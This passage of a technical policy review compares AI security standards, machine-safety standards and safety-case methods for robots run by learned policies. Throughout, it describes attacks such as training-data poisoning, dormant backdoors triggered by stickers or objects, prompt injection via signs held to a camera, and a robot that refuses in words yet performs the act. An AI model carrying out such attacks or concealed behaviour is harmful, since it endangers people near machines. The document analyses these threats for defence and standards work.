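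For products that remain covered, much depends on the meaning of "safety component". Under the agreed text of the amendments, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an AI system fulfils a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety. AI that serves only automation, convenience or user assistance does not count, even inside a product subject to safety rules. A maker could therefore argue that a policy which steers a surgical camera merely assists the surgeon. The Act's original definition had a second test, which also covered components whose failure endangers people. How the two tests fit together will matter a great deal for a learned policy, which is meant to move something but can hurt someone if it fails.

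### The draft standard behind Article 15

Article 15 lists threats but leaves the engineering details to a harmonised standard. JTC 21 has drafted that standard, prEN 18282, which was published for comment as CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft covers only threats specific to AI and leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the German standards body's description of the project, adds that the draft is not specific to any sector.

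The draft has the provider first describe the system's circumstances, then identify its vulnerabilities and the threats to it, decide which risks are relevant, select measures, test them and document the result. The clause on measures follows Article 15 closely. For data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, it divides the measures into prevention, detection, response, resolution and control. The clause on testing covers resistance to poisoning, adversarial attacks with different assumptions about what the attacker knows, and red-team exercises, in which testers play the attacker. It also has a section on acceptance criteria, which ETSI's standard lacks.

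The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small change that causes a significantly different and unwanted behaviour. A handwritten sign telling the arm to put the box on the floor doesn't fit this definition, because the words are not a small distortion of an input. The draft separately defines indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that the system later processes. Its examples of such data are documents, web content and retrieved information, but it counts sensor data among a model's inputs, so a sign in front of a camera should qualify. Liu, Guo and colleagues wanted designers to distinguish between these two kinds of attack.

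Under the draft, if a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may use another and justify the choice in the technical documentation. This flexibility is sensible in a young field, where a fixed list of defences would soon be out of date. However, two robot makers could meet the same clause with very different levels of protection, and an assessor would have to judge whether each justification is good enough.

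Makers cannot yet rely on the draft, which Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's government site on standards and quality, lists as still under development. Its public enquiry began in May 2026, and DIN took comments in Germany until 15 July. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act was EN 18286 on quality management, which the European Commission cited in the Official Journal in autumn 2026. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17, which concerns the provider's management system, but not with Article 15.

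The whole set of AI Act standards is late. The Commission first wanted them by April 2025, then by August, according to *Σε πλήρη εφαρμογή η Πράξη της ΕΕ για την ΤΝ*, a report in the Cypriot newspaper Politis on a European Parliament research note. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided that, as an exceptional measure, they may skip the formal vote when an enquiry has a positive result and leave the comments for the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a weakness that a robotics expert pointed out during the enquiry could remain in the first edition.

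### International and American guidance

ISO and the IEC are preparing their own document, ISO/IEC 27090, on security threats to AI systems. It gives guidance, not requirements, on recognising and reducing these threats over a system's life. The European draft takes its definition of data poisoning from ISO/IEC 27090 and, in May 2026, still cited it as a draft international standard.

The 2025 edition of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2, is final and provides a common vocabulary rather than requirements. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, such as making a system unavailable, causing wrong outputs or extracting private information. It also sorts them by what the attacker controls, which may be the training data, the model, the later inputs or only the ability to send queries. A robot maker can use these categories as a checklist for threat modelling. For the warehouse arm, a visitor with a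 printed sticker controls some inputs, a demonstration contractor controls some training data, and an intruder on the update server may control the model. The taxonomy also lists known defences against the attacks and describes their limitations.

A second NIST project would turn such knowledge into controls. In August 2025, the agency proposed a series called Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems. An overlay selects controls from SP 800-53, NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, and adapts them to a particular kind of system. The proposal had five use cases: generative AI assistants, predictive AI that an organisation uses or fine-tunes, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI development. US federal agencies, unlike private warehouses, already have to choose controls from the catalogue for their information systems, so an overlay could influence what they demand from suppliers.

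### Medical devices

Medical devices are the clearest example of a physical product for which official guidance mentions attacks on AI. In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on what makers should submit when seeking permission to sell a device with AI functions. It covers both standalone software and AI built into hardware, so it applies to a surgical robot with a learned function.

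The section on cybersecurity lists data poisoning, model evasion, data leakage, and the theft of a model or of information about its training. It also treats overfitting, bias and performance drift as problems an attacker might cause or exploit. Overfitting occurs when a model learns its training examples too closely and performs badly on new patients. An attacker could introduce bias through the data or trigger it with a backdoor. Performance drift occurs when the data a model receives in use comes to differ from the data it learned from. The FDA asks makers to consider malicious as well as innocent causes of these problems, and to include testing suited to the model's risks.

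Suppose a surgical robot uses a learned policy to keep its camera pointed at the surgeon's instruments. Someone who poisoned the training videos might make the camera drift away whenever a certain brand of surgical clip appears. Under the draft, the maker would describe that threat in the same submission as the robot's clinical performance, so the reviewer could ask what happens to the patient if the camera moves at the wrong moment.

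The January 2025 text is a draft for comment, and even final FDA guidance only makes recommendations. The binding rule behind it is section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which requires makers of internet-capable devices to plan for vulnerabilities, provide updates and supply a list of software components, but doesn't mention AI models. A related FDA guidance, first finalised in December 2024, covers predetermined change control plans. A maker can use such a plan to get future changes to a model approved in advance, by describing the changes, the tests each must pass and their likely effects. That ties a change of weights to evidence about the device's performance, although the guidance is mainly about safe improvement, not attacks.

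### Fine-tuning an openly published model

A hypothetical company makes robot arms for warehouses and wants to build on OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that a team from Stanford and other institutions published in 2024. The company downloads the weights, records 500 demonstrations on its own arm, and uses them to fine-tune the model (train it further) for a particular task. It then sells the arm and maintains the model. A customer has asked it to follow EN 304 223.

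Under ETSI's definitions, the company is a developer because it adapts a model. It also acts as a system operator, because it embeds the model and maintains it, and as a data custodian for its own recordings. Its file would have to include:

- the problem it wants to solve, the AI security risks and its plans for reducing them;
- a risk assessment and due diligence on the published model;
- a justification for using the model, if the original is not well documented or secured, with the compensating controls;
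- an audit trail of the fine-tuning, including datasets, model versions and prompts;
- guidance for the warehouse on the policy's limits and the ways it may fail.

The company must also re-run evaluations on the downloaded model instead of relying on the published scores, and test the finished system. If it buys an adapter, a small file of extra weights that changes a base model's behaviour, it must assess the adapter as another external component. Liu, Chen and colleagues list malicious adapters as one way to corrupt a model during training.

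The company can name the person who recorded each of its 500 demonstrations, keep the originals and watch them all again. For the rest of the training, it relies on other people's records. The OpenVLA team trained the model on about 970,000 robot demonstrations from a collection to which many laboratories had contributed. The company can trace these to named datasets, but it can't establish whether somebody in one of those laboratories altered a few recordings.

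OpenVLA includes Llama 2, a language model from Meta, and vision models that other teams had already trained. Meta described Llama 2's training data as publicly available online data but did not publish a list of sources. If a researcher reported that a website had been poisoned, the robot company could not look up whether its arm's policy had learned from it.

ETSI's standard doesn't close this gap, partly because it is not intended to cover academics who build AI systems only for research and never deploy them. A university team may therefore release weights without the hashes and data records that commercial developers are expected to provide under the standard, leaving the robot company with a model whose history nobody was required to record.

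Re-running evaluations would not fill the gap either, because a dormant backdoor does not affect ordinary scores. Fine-tuning on clean demonstrations might weaken the hidden behaviour or leave it unchanged. The company could meet every applicable provision and still not know whether its arm carries a backdoor. Its paperwork would have some value, though limited, because the customer would learn from it that part of the model's history is unknown, and the company could quickly identify every affected arm if someone later exposed a fault in the original model.

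### From the model's output to the arm's movement

Robot engineers make the more basic complaint that these documents cover the model only up to its output, which is where the danger to people begins. The documents do contain little about physical action.

| Document | Binding? | Robots or physical action |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems once the duties apply | No mention of robots, but the Act defines AI systems as able to influence physical environments |
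| EN 304 223 | No | No mention of robots; "autonomous systems" appear only in the definition of affected third parties |
| prEN 18282 | No, still a draft | Uses the Act's definition and mentions harm to health and safety |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | No, guidance | Scope covers AI systems in general and does not single out robots |
| NIST AI 100-2 | No, voluntary | Includes physical inputs, such as stickers on road signs |
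| NIST's proposed AI overlays | Not by themselves | None of the five use cases is a robot |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices | No, draft recommendations | Covers AI in physical medical devices |

The European draft defines cybersecurity risk in terms of loss or disruption from an incident to an AI system, and one of its notes refers to harm to an organisation. A provider could easily apply this definition to a stolen model or a day's lost production. It fits a physical injury, such as a crushed hand, less naturally, even though the draft's introduction acknowledges that attacks can harm people's health.

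Physical action also changes the security problem. Liu, Guo and colleagues point out that a harmful answer from a chatbot usually remains information, while a robot's controller turns the model's output into motion. A small error in one movement changes what the camera sees next, so errors can build up, and nobody can undo a collision. Their survey also describes BadRobot, a study which found that a robot can refuse a request in words and still carry it out. Testers who read only the text output would count such a refusal as a success. Steps that are each safe can also add up to an unsafe path, as Liu, Chen and colleagues note, so a test that judges a robot arm's outputs one at a time could pass every step of a movement that ends at someone's head.

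Defenders of the model-centred approach reply that the division of work is deliberate. The same language model may draft emails in one product and plan a robot's movements in another, so its developer cannot know how heavy the robot's arm will be or who will stand beside it. The robot maker does know, and machine-safety standards already cover speed, force and distance. JTC 21 therefore expects providers to use its draft alongside other harmonised standards. Adding a table of permissible forces to the draft would only duplicate what ISO's robotics experts have done better.

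This is a good reason not to put everything in one document, but separate documents work only if the robot maker has to connect AI security to machine safety, and for factory machinery that duty is hard to find. The analysis in the December 2025 draft of EN 50742 starts from a finished list of hazards and covers how someone might defeat the safeguards. The AI standards cover how someone might corrupt the model, and their analysis stops at a wrong output. A robot maker could complete both analyses without considering what the arm would do to the person next to it if a poisoned demonstration had taught it the wrong path. The FDA's draft comes closest to making the connection, because one maker submits the AI threats and the device's performance to the same reviewer.

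### The five coverage questions

EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to track, authenticate and secure their AI assets, and requires developers to protect confidential weights. The European draft deals with attempts to extract a model through its outputs and with tampered pretrained components, but it leaves ordinary file and server security to other standards. A maker that used only the draft could therefore protect a model against extraction through queries but still store its weights on an unsecured server.

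The AI security rules cover training data and model suppliers much better than the rules for machines do. ETSI requires records of public data, checks on inputs and due diligence on suppliers, and Article 15 of the EU AI Act names both data poisoning and model poisoning. The rules are weakest on a model's history, because a robot maker can meet these duties in full for its own recordings and still have almost nothing to examine about how the underlying model was trained.

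All the documents address adversarial inputs in some form, but only Article 15 and prEN 18282 are on course to bind anyone in Europe. Article 15 covers high-risk systems, and prEN 18282 would bind indirectly if the Commission cites it. ETSI's single sentence requires the system to withstand attacks but doesn't specify how strong they may be. The acceptance criteria in prEN 18282 could make the duty more concrete if assessors can apply them to a moving robot as well as to an image classifier.

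These documents set few limits on behaviour. ETSI's rule on permissions can block a policy's access to settings it does not need to change, Article 15 mentions fail-safe plans, and the European draft has a section on limiting the impact of model poisoning. None of these provisions specifies how fast an arm may move near a person or which objects it may pick up.

For models in service, ETSI requires logging but makes analysis optional. Article 72 of the AI Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse performance data after sale, and the FDA's draft encourages makers to watch for declining performance. These measures suit gradual changes, such as a robot arm dropping slightly more boxes each month. A backdoor triggered once, by someone holding up a particular sticker, would appear in the log only after the arm had moved.

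## Limiting what the machine can do whatever its model commands

A protective stop can halt an arm that is swinging towards someone, even if nobody knows why the learned policy gave the command. Many machine-safety engineers would therefore not rely on the policy for safety at all, and would put simpler controls, which they can verify separately, between it and the motors. The policy still determines how the arm packs a box, for example, but the controls limit how fast the arm moves, how close it comes to a person and how hard it can press.

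Limiting what the machine can do was the normal approach long before vision-language-action models. *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards for AI in the workplace, notes that a 2020 ISO and IEC report on trustworthy AI added little on safety-critical functions and only referred readers to classic ones such as light barriers, which stop a machine when someone breaks a beam. Feng and colleagues give a reason for this approach that applies to newer robots: a filter that screens text for harmful instructions does not check whether a movement suits the arm's mechanics or its surroundings, and an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement.

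### Safety functions and performance levels

Machine-safety standards form a hierarchy. As *AI at work* explains, IEC 61508 is the basic standard for the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems, and ISO 13849 and IEC 62061 adapt it to machinery. Standards for particular machines, such as ISO 10218 for industrial robots, come below these but take precedence where they differ.

Under ISO 13849, the designer first defines each safety function, for example "the arm stops before a person can touch it". The designer then assesses how severe an injury could be, how often people are exposed to the danger and whether they could avoid it. These answers determine the performance level the function needs, from a to e. Each level corresponds to a range of rates for dangerous failures, which are those that leave the function unable to work when needed.

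| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|
| a | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| b | 3 in a million to 1 in 100,000 |
| c | 1 in a million to 3 in a million |
| d | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million |
| e | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |

An arm needs level d if it could crush a hand, moves too quickly to dodge and is seldom approached by people. Level d was also the default in the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. If a company runs 1,000 such arms for 6,000 hours a year each, level d allows between 0.6 and 6 dangerous failures a year across the fleet. After such a failure, the arm's stop would not work, but this injures someone only if a person gets in the way before a self-test or an inspection finds the fault.

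Engineers can calculate such rates because they know how often relays, sensors and processors fail. They can also add self-tests that catch most faults early, and a second channel so that one broken relay does not disable the stop. Program errors do not occur at random, so for software the standard relies on a disciplined development process instead.

A learned policy offers neither basis, because nobody has failure rates for its weights and no programmer wrote its behaviour. Testing alone would require about three million hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below one per million hours. A single arm running 6,000 hours a year would need 500 years, and the test would have to restart each time the developer retrained the policy.

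### Limits on speed, separation and force

The 2025 edition of ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1*, which covers the robot itself, applies this method to industrial robots. It has clauses on emergency and protective stops, speed monitoring, stopping time and stopping distance. It also sorts robots into two classes with different functional-safety requirements and includes a test of the maximum force a robot in the first class can exert.

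A speed limit is the simplest of these controls. The safety controller measures the arm's speed and stops the arm if it exceeds a set value. The traditional limit is 250 millimetres a second when a worker inside the robot's fence guides it with hand controls.

Speed and separation monitoring ties the permitted speed to the distance from the nearest person, so that the arm can always stop before they touch. Power and force limiting allows contact but restricts how hard the arm can hit or squeeze. ISO/TS 15066 gives limits for each part of the body. A robot may press with up to 140 newtons on a trapped hand, roughly the weight of 14 kilograms, but with only 65 newtons on a face. A heavy arm hits harder than a light one at the same speed, so the integrator has to convert the force limit into a speed limit for that arm and its load.

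ISO has moved most of the requirements of ISO/TS 15066 into Part 2 of ISO 10218, because working safely beside people depends on the whole application, not just the robot. For the same reason, the 2025 edition avoids the term "collaborative robot". An integrator can validate an arm, its gripper, the boxes and the packing task together as a collaborative application. But a learned policy makes it easy to change the task by typing a new instruction. If a warehouse starts using the arm to unpack glass bottles, the earlier validation may no longer apply, even though the hardware is unchanged.

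The standard is for workplaces that exclude the public. That includes warehouses, but not homes, hospitals or the military.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers who apply the same idea to learned controllers call it run-time assurance. It works as a loop:

1. The learned policy proposes the next movement.
2. A monitor combines the proposal with independent measurements of the arm and its surroundings, and predicts the state that would result.
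3. The monitor checks whether that state lies within a safe set.
4. If it does, the command goes to the motors unchanged.
5. If it does not, a verified controller takes over and slows, stops or redirects the arm.
6. The policy gets control back once the arm is well inside the safe set again.

The safe set contains only the states from which the verified controller can still prevent harm, which is stricter than requiring no contact. If an arm is half a metre from someone's head and moving towards it at two metres a second, the controller probably can't stop it in time.

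The check can often be reduced to one number, *h*, the distance available minus the distance needed. The arm is in the safe set as long as *h* is zero or more. Some designs use a control barrier function to adjust the command gently instead of switching controllers at the boundary. This requires that d*h*/d*t* ≥ −α*h*, where α is a positive constant that the designer chooses. This lets *h* shrink quickly while it is large, more slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all once it reaches zero. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring how controllable a robot is by how often it satisfies such conditions and how fast its hardware interlocks respond.

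Fighter aircraft provide some evidence that this works. The automatic ground collision avoidance system on US F-16s compares the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map. It takes over at the last moment when recovery is possible, pulls the aircraft up and returns control to the pilot. The system has saved several pilots without having to detect whether they had fainted, become disoriented or fixated on a target.

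*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a monitor for AI in cars. It is meant to detect silent failures, in which a model gives a wrong result without any sign of a fault, and then put the car into a safe state. Under ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, the maker could then base the safety argument on the monitor instead of having to show that the AI never fails. But the monitor has to detect that the model's result is wrong, which may be almost as hard as producing the right one. A distance check is easier, because it only needs the positions of the person and the arm.

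### A person walks towards the arm

Suppose someone walks towards the warehouse arm while the policy wants to speed up in their direction. ISO/TS 15066 adds up everything that could close the gap before the arm comes to rest:

*S* = *v*ₕ(*T*ᵣ + *T*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*T*ᵣ + *B* + *C* + *Z*

*S* is the distance needed. The person walks at speed *v*ₕ throughout the reaction time *T*ᵣ and the stopping time *T*ₛ. The arm continues at speed *v*ᵣ during the reaction time and then travels the braking distance *B*. *C* allows for a hand that reaches ahead of the body, and *Z* covers measurement errors.

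Safety engineers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres a second. The other inputs are illustrative. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the arm takes 0.4 seconds to stop from 1 metre a second, or 0.1 seconds from 0.25 metres a second. The scanner detects only legs, so *C* is 0.85 metres, and the measurement errors total 0.12 metres.

| Contribution, in metres | Arm at 1 m/s | Arm at 0.25 m/s |
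|---|---|---|
| Person's walk until the arm has stopped | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Arm's travel until it has stopped | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Reach of an outstretched hand | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Measurement errors | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| **Distance needed** | **2.07** | **1.33** |

The person is 1.6 metres away, and the arm is moving at 0.25 metres a second when the policy commands 1 metre a second. At the higher speed, *h* would be 1.6 − 2.07 = −0.47, so the monitor rejects the command. At the present speed, *h* is +0.27, so the arm may continue at that speed. If the person keeps walking, *h* reaches zero at 1.33 metres and the safety controller stops the arm. Before the arm comes to rest, the person covers 0.32 metres and the arm 0.04. The remaining 0.97 metres allows for the person's outstretched hand and measurement errors.

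The model is not part of this calculation, but it can affect one of the inputs. If the model's commands make the arm pick up a load that doubles the stopping time and the braking distance, the arm needs 2.91 metres at full speed instead of 2.07. The integrator must therefore base the calculation on the heaviest load the arm can lift, or have the safety controller measure the load. ISO's Part 1 has a clause on payload settings and a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance.

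### How close AI comes to the safety function

It can be hard to tell whether a model is inside a safety function. The technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (ISO/IEC TR 5469, 2024) classifies AI by how it is used, on a scale of six levels, and by how well engineers can assure it. The examples below are hypothetical.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example in the warehouse |
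|---|---|---|
| A1 | Makes automatic decisions within the safety system | A camera model alone triggers the stop when it sees a person |
| A2 | Works within the safety system but makes no automatic decisions about its function | A model warns technicians that the safety scanner is getting dirty |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop the safety system, with or without automatic decisions | An AI tool drafts part of the stop program |
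| C | Lies outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly | A policy often heads towards people, so the stop has to work more often |
| D | Lies outside it and cannot affect it, because of separation and control of its behaviour | A policy can move the arm only within independent limits |

The second scale has three technology classes. Flehmig, Lundteigen and Yin (2026) explain in *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* that engineers can develop and review class I with existing functional-safety techniques, class II only partly and class III not at all. A vision-language-action model probably belongs in class III. Even so, existing risk-reduction measures are enough at level D, and the developer may let the model keep learning in operation. Continued learning would be a serious problem at level A1 because, according to the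 technical report's introduction, a function that keeps changing moves away from the behaviour engineers tested.

Robot makers have an obvious reason to claim level D. An assessor could object that the warehouse arm's policy belongs at level C. The policy cannot disable the protective stop, but if it moves the arm toward people ten times as often, the arm is more likely to injure someone after the stop fails and before anyone notices the failure.

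Flehmig and colleagues apply level D to ships that refuel with compressed hydrogen. Their AI system forecasts how leaked hydrogen will spread in a confined space, so that operators can act early and try to avoid a costly, disruptive shutdown. Nobody's life depends on the forecast, because a conventional controller shuts down the refuelling whenever the gas reaches the lowest concentration that can burn, regardless of what the AI system predicts.

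The technical report suggests three architectures for containing errors. The first adds a conventional backup that takes over when a detector finds unsafe conditions. The second adds a supervisor that restricts the AI to a safe range of actions. The third runs several models and compares their outputs, but it protects less against poisoning than against random errors, since models trained on the same corrupted recordings may all produce the same dangerous movement.

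The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) records that India adopted the report unchanged as a national standard in June 2024. Adoption did not make the report's advice mandatory.

The report's successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, will contain requirements. Part 1 sets them out, and work on it began in May 2024. DIN notes that users should apply it together with existing functional-safety standards. Part 2 is guidance, according to the *New Work Item Proposal* from BSI, the British standards body. Part 3 is a collection of examples, and comments on a committee draft of it closed on 11 April 2026. Flehmig and colleagues still described the specification as a committee draft in October 2026, so a robot maker cannot yet rely on it. Another BSI notice on the series mentions only "general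 considerations" on how security threats can affect an AI system's safety, which suggests that even the finished text will leave most of the detail on attacks to other standards.

### Government advice on AI and safety decisions

Government cybersecurity agencies take a similar position. CISA wrote *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) with eight other agencies from the US and six allied countries. It covers equipment that monitors or controls physical processes, for example in dams, water treatment and traffic systems. The agencies advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently and can produce plausible but false information.

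The advice does not mention vision-language-action models, but many of them are built on a language model and inherit its weaknesses. A robot maker could still use such a model to choose movements, as long as something else checks that each movement is safe.

CISA and its partners also recommend that operators set thresholds at which a plant returns to conventional automation or manual control, and plan how to bypass or replace an AI system that fails. The agencies want operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Human involvement is realistic at a water plant where a change takes minutes. But nobody can approve each command to a robot arm that receives dozens every second, so the arm needs an automatic limit instead.

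The agencies depart from traditional machine safety in one passage, where they suggest that operators can move from fixed software safety thresholds to anomaly detection, which looks for unusual patterns, as they gain experience. This could reveal subtle faults that a fixed threshold misses. But if the detector is a learned model, the operator is again trusting a model with safety. A cautious robot maker would add the detector and keep the fixed limit.

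The guidance is voluntary and is for owners and operators of critical infrastructure, a group that may not include those who run an ordinary packing warehouse.

### What an independent limit achieves and what it needs

An independent limit works the same way whether the policy makes an error, has been poisoned or receives deceptive input. In the worked example, the monitor would reject the request for 1 metre a second if it resulted from a bad demonstration, a backdoor, a sign held up to the camera, an ordinary error or a remote model whose weights someone had replaced.

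Setting the limit does not require inspecting the model either. The company that fine-tuned OpenVLA can measure how long its arm takes to stop, even though it cannot trace the model's full history. It can also install a retrained policy without recalculating the separation distance, as long as the arm, its loads and its tasks stay within the integrator's assumptions. For a company that buys in its model, this is a considerable advantage over any method that depends on the developer's records.

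These benefits depend on independent sensing. The warehouse arm has a separate safety scanner that triggers its protective stop, so a printed pattern that hides a person from the policy's cameras does not hide them from the scanner. A maker that saved money by using the same cameras for both would lose that protection. Flehmig and colleagues let the same hydrogen sensors feed the AI system and the emergency shutdown. The shutdown does not depend on the AI system's forecast, but a faulty or manipulated sensor could mislead both. Separate sensors can still be attacked, for example by aiming a laser at the scanner, but the attacker has to deceive two different devices at once.

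The limit's settings also need protection. If an intruder changed the assumed walking speed in the worked example to zero, the distance needed at 1 metre a second would drop from 2.07 metres to 1.27. The monitor would then approve the dangerous command at 1.6 metres, although no component had failed. The default passwords on MiR's safety controllers allowed a cruder change. The main purpose of EN 50742 is to prevent such changes.

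Finally, the machine needs a safe state to fall back to. For an arm bolted to the floor, this is usually standing still, but a stopped arm can keep someone's hand pinned, so ISO's Part 1 has a clause on moving the robot without drive power. Stopping works less well for a two-legged robot, which may fall over.

### The five coverage questions

The robot and machine-safety standards do little to protect the model file. The limited cybersecurity requirements in ISO 10218 may cover altered weights, but not theft of the model. The technical report on AI has a clause on protecting data and parameters, and CISA and its partners recommend access controls, encryption and auditing for AI systems, but neither is binding.

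ISO 10218 does not deal with training data or model suppliers, and its supporters think it doesn't need to. The CISA guidance covers these topics most fully, advising operators to guard against data poisoning and to have suppliers disclose how their products use AI, where the models run and what software they contain.

The technical report has a clause on adversarial inputs, and CISA and its partners want operators to include these inputs in their threat models. A robot that meets ISO 10218 may be as easy to deceive as any other, but the standard restricts what the deceived robot can do, which helps if the deception would cause a fast or forceful collision.

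This family of documents is strongest on limits to behaviour. ISO 10218 and ISO 13849 give designers measurable limits and a required reliability for the controls that enforce them, which none of the AI security standards does. However, ISO 10218 is voluntary and does not cover many of the places where makers now want to put general-purpose robots, such as homes and hospitals.

Safety functions monitor speed and separation continuously, but only to decide whether the arm may keep moving. No clause heading in ISO's Part 1 covers collecting or reviewing protective stops over time. CISA and its partners do recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs and checking them for anomalies. An operator who followed that advice could spot an arm that kept triggering its protective stop and take its policy out of service before the stop failed.

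## Judging the whole system's behaviour by argument and evidence

A delivery robot that stops whenever something comes too close will seldom run anyone over, but it may stop on a pedestrian crossing just as the lights change. A car could then hit the robot or swerve into someone, even though the distance limit worked. Supporters of the safety case see this problem as typical of learned machines. A learned policy can fail in more ways than anyone can list, so they doubt that any set of controls shows that a machine is safe. They want the maker to argue from evidence that the whole system behaves acceptably in its intended setting, and to keep checking that argument after release.

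The method is much older than learned policies. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, Britain began requiring operators of offshore installations to submit a safety case to the regulator. An operator could follow every detailed rule and still overlook how one failure would lead to the next.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

A claim is a statement about the machine that could turn out to be false, such as "the robot stops before it touches a person standing in its path". Evidence supports the claim and can include test results, calculations or operating records. The argument explains why that evidence is enough. An assumption is something accepted without proof in the argument, such as that the pavement is dry. If an assumption is false, the claim may be false too, even if every test result was genuine.

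The claims form a tree. The broad claim at the top is that the machine is acceptably safe in stated conditions, which engineers call its operational design domain. The maker divides this claim into narrower ones until evidence directly supports each one.

Suppose a company runs 40-kilogram delivery robots on the pavements of one town, at up to 1.5 metres a second, by day and night but never in snow. A learned perception model detects people, kerbs and vehicles in the camera images, and a planner steers the robot using the model's output. The company's safety case might include the following four claims.

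| Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The robot stops for people on the pavement | Track tests with dummies, and records of supervised trips | The town's residents resemble the dummies in size, clothing and mobility aids |
| It starts to cross a road only if it can finish in time | Timed runs at every crossing on its routes | The council announces changes to the traffic lights |
| If someone has corrupted the perception model so that it misses a person, the robot still stops before hitting them | Tests with the model's output replaced, and checks on a separate brake | The corruption has not reached the separate brake |
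| Staff notice when one of these claims stops being true | Drills with deliberate faults | The robot keeps its mobile connection |

For the third claim, the company assumes that poisoned recordings have left the model unable to detect anyone in a yellow coat, rather than trying to prove that nobody can corrupt the model. It relies on a depth sensor, with its own processor and no learned component, that applies the brakes when anything is within 1.2 metres of the robot's front.

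The most useful evidence comes from runs in which engineers replace the model's output with "nothing ahead". These runs cover any corruption that hides a person, so the engineers don't have to find the yellow coat. Feng and colleagues similarly propose measuring how often and how quickly robots' fallback routines work after someone deliberately introduces a fault. The company also needs evidence that the depth sensor detects dark clothing, wheelchairs and small children in the rain, and that an intruder on the model's computer can't change the sensor's settings or delay its signal.

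The company's argument rests on an unwritten assumption that people stand still. If the robot reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 2 metres per second squared, it travels 0.30 metres before braking and 0.56 metres while braking, so it stops within 0.86 metres. A reviewer asks about a toddler who runs towards the robot at 2 metres a second. If they start 1.2 metres apart, they collide while the robot is still moving at 1.2 metres a second. The company could trigger the brakes at 2.8 metres, but the robot would then get stuck on any busy pavement. Alternatively, it could slow the robot to 0.5 metres a second near people, at which speed it stops in time.

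A corrupted model might also falsely detect people and make the robot stop halfway across a road. The depth sensor doesn't prevent this, so the company needs another claim with its own evidence.

The case would be weaker still if the separate check were a learned model that predicts what will happen next. Liu, Chen and colleagues call the resulting problem a "predictive safety illusion", in which a wrong but confident prediction makes a dangerous action look approved. The company would then have to show that whatever corrupted the first model had not also corrupted the second.

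### Standards for the argument

UL 4600, first published in 2020 by the American standards organisation UL, is based entirely on the safety case. It covers autonomous products that work without human supervision, though most of its detail concerns road vehicles. It lists the topics a safety case must address, and the maker has to justify leaving out some of them. An independent assessor then reviews the safety case. The standard sets no maximum crash rate and prescribes no particular test.

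For a learned component, the maker must argue that the training data suit the operating conditions, including rare events, and that the final test data are separate from the training data. After a robot's release, UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators, which attach a measurable threshold to a claim. If the delivery company claims that its robots stop at least 30 centimetres short of people, but records show them regularly stopping at 10, the claim is false even though nobody was hurt. The company must then fix the robot or revise the argument.

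ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though no component has failed. For example, a robot might drive into a large mirror that two workers are carrying along the pavement. Its camera works and its perception model runs as trained, but the model mistakes the reflection for an empty street. ISO 21448 calls the mirror a triggering condition and the model's weakness a functional insufficiency. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the maker knows about them. The maker must reduce the known hazardous situations and search for unknown ones until the remaining risk is acceptable.

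ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse but excludes cybersecurity threats. It therefore covers a poster that happens to resemble an empty street, but not one printed to deceive the robot, which is a matter for security engineering. The same test images might serve for both, but in a company with separate safety and security teams, neither might take responsibility for the deceptive poster.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), applies this kind of reasoning to AI in production vehicles. It has separate clauses on data, on deriving safety requirements with metrics and thresholds, and on choosing an architecture. According to ISO, it describes properties of AI systems that a maker can use to build a convincing safety claim, but does not cover particular methods, such as deep neural networks, in detail. Unlike the draft of EN 50742 on machinery, it includes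 interactions with AI outside the vehicle that can affect safety, so a maker must also consider such interactions with a model in a data centre.

Its scope covers dangerous behaviour caused by inadequate outputs, systematic errors and random hardware errors, but does not list deliberate attack as a cause. A poisoned model would also produce bad outputs, and the checks on data could catch some poisoned recordings, but a check for honest labelling mistakes may miss a recording that someone altered to look normal. The document is a publicly available specification, a form ISO uses when a field needs something quickly. According to ISO's record, it has been due for revision since February 2026.

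ISO/TS 5083 is guidance on the safety of the automated vehicle as a whole. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* gives its scope as design, testing and activities after release for automation levels 3 and 4. At level 3 a person must take over when asked, and at level 4 the vehicle can drive without one within its operating conditions. The guidance exempts systems that were already in use or under development when it was published.

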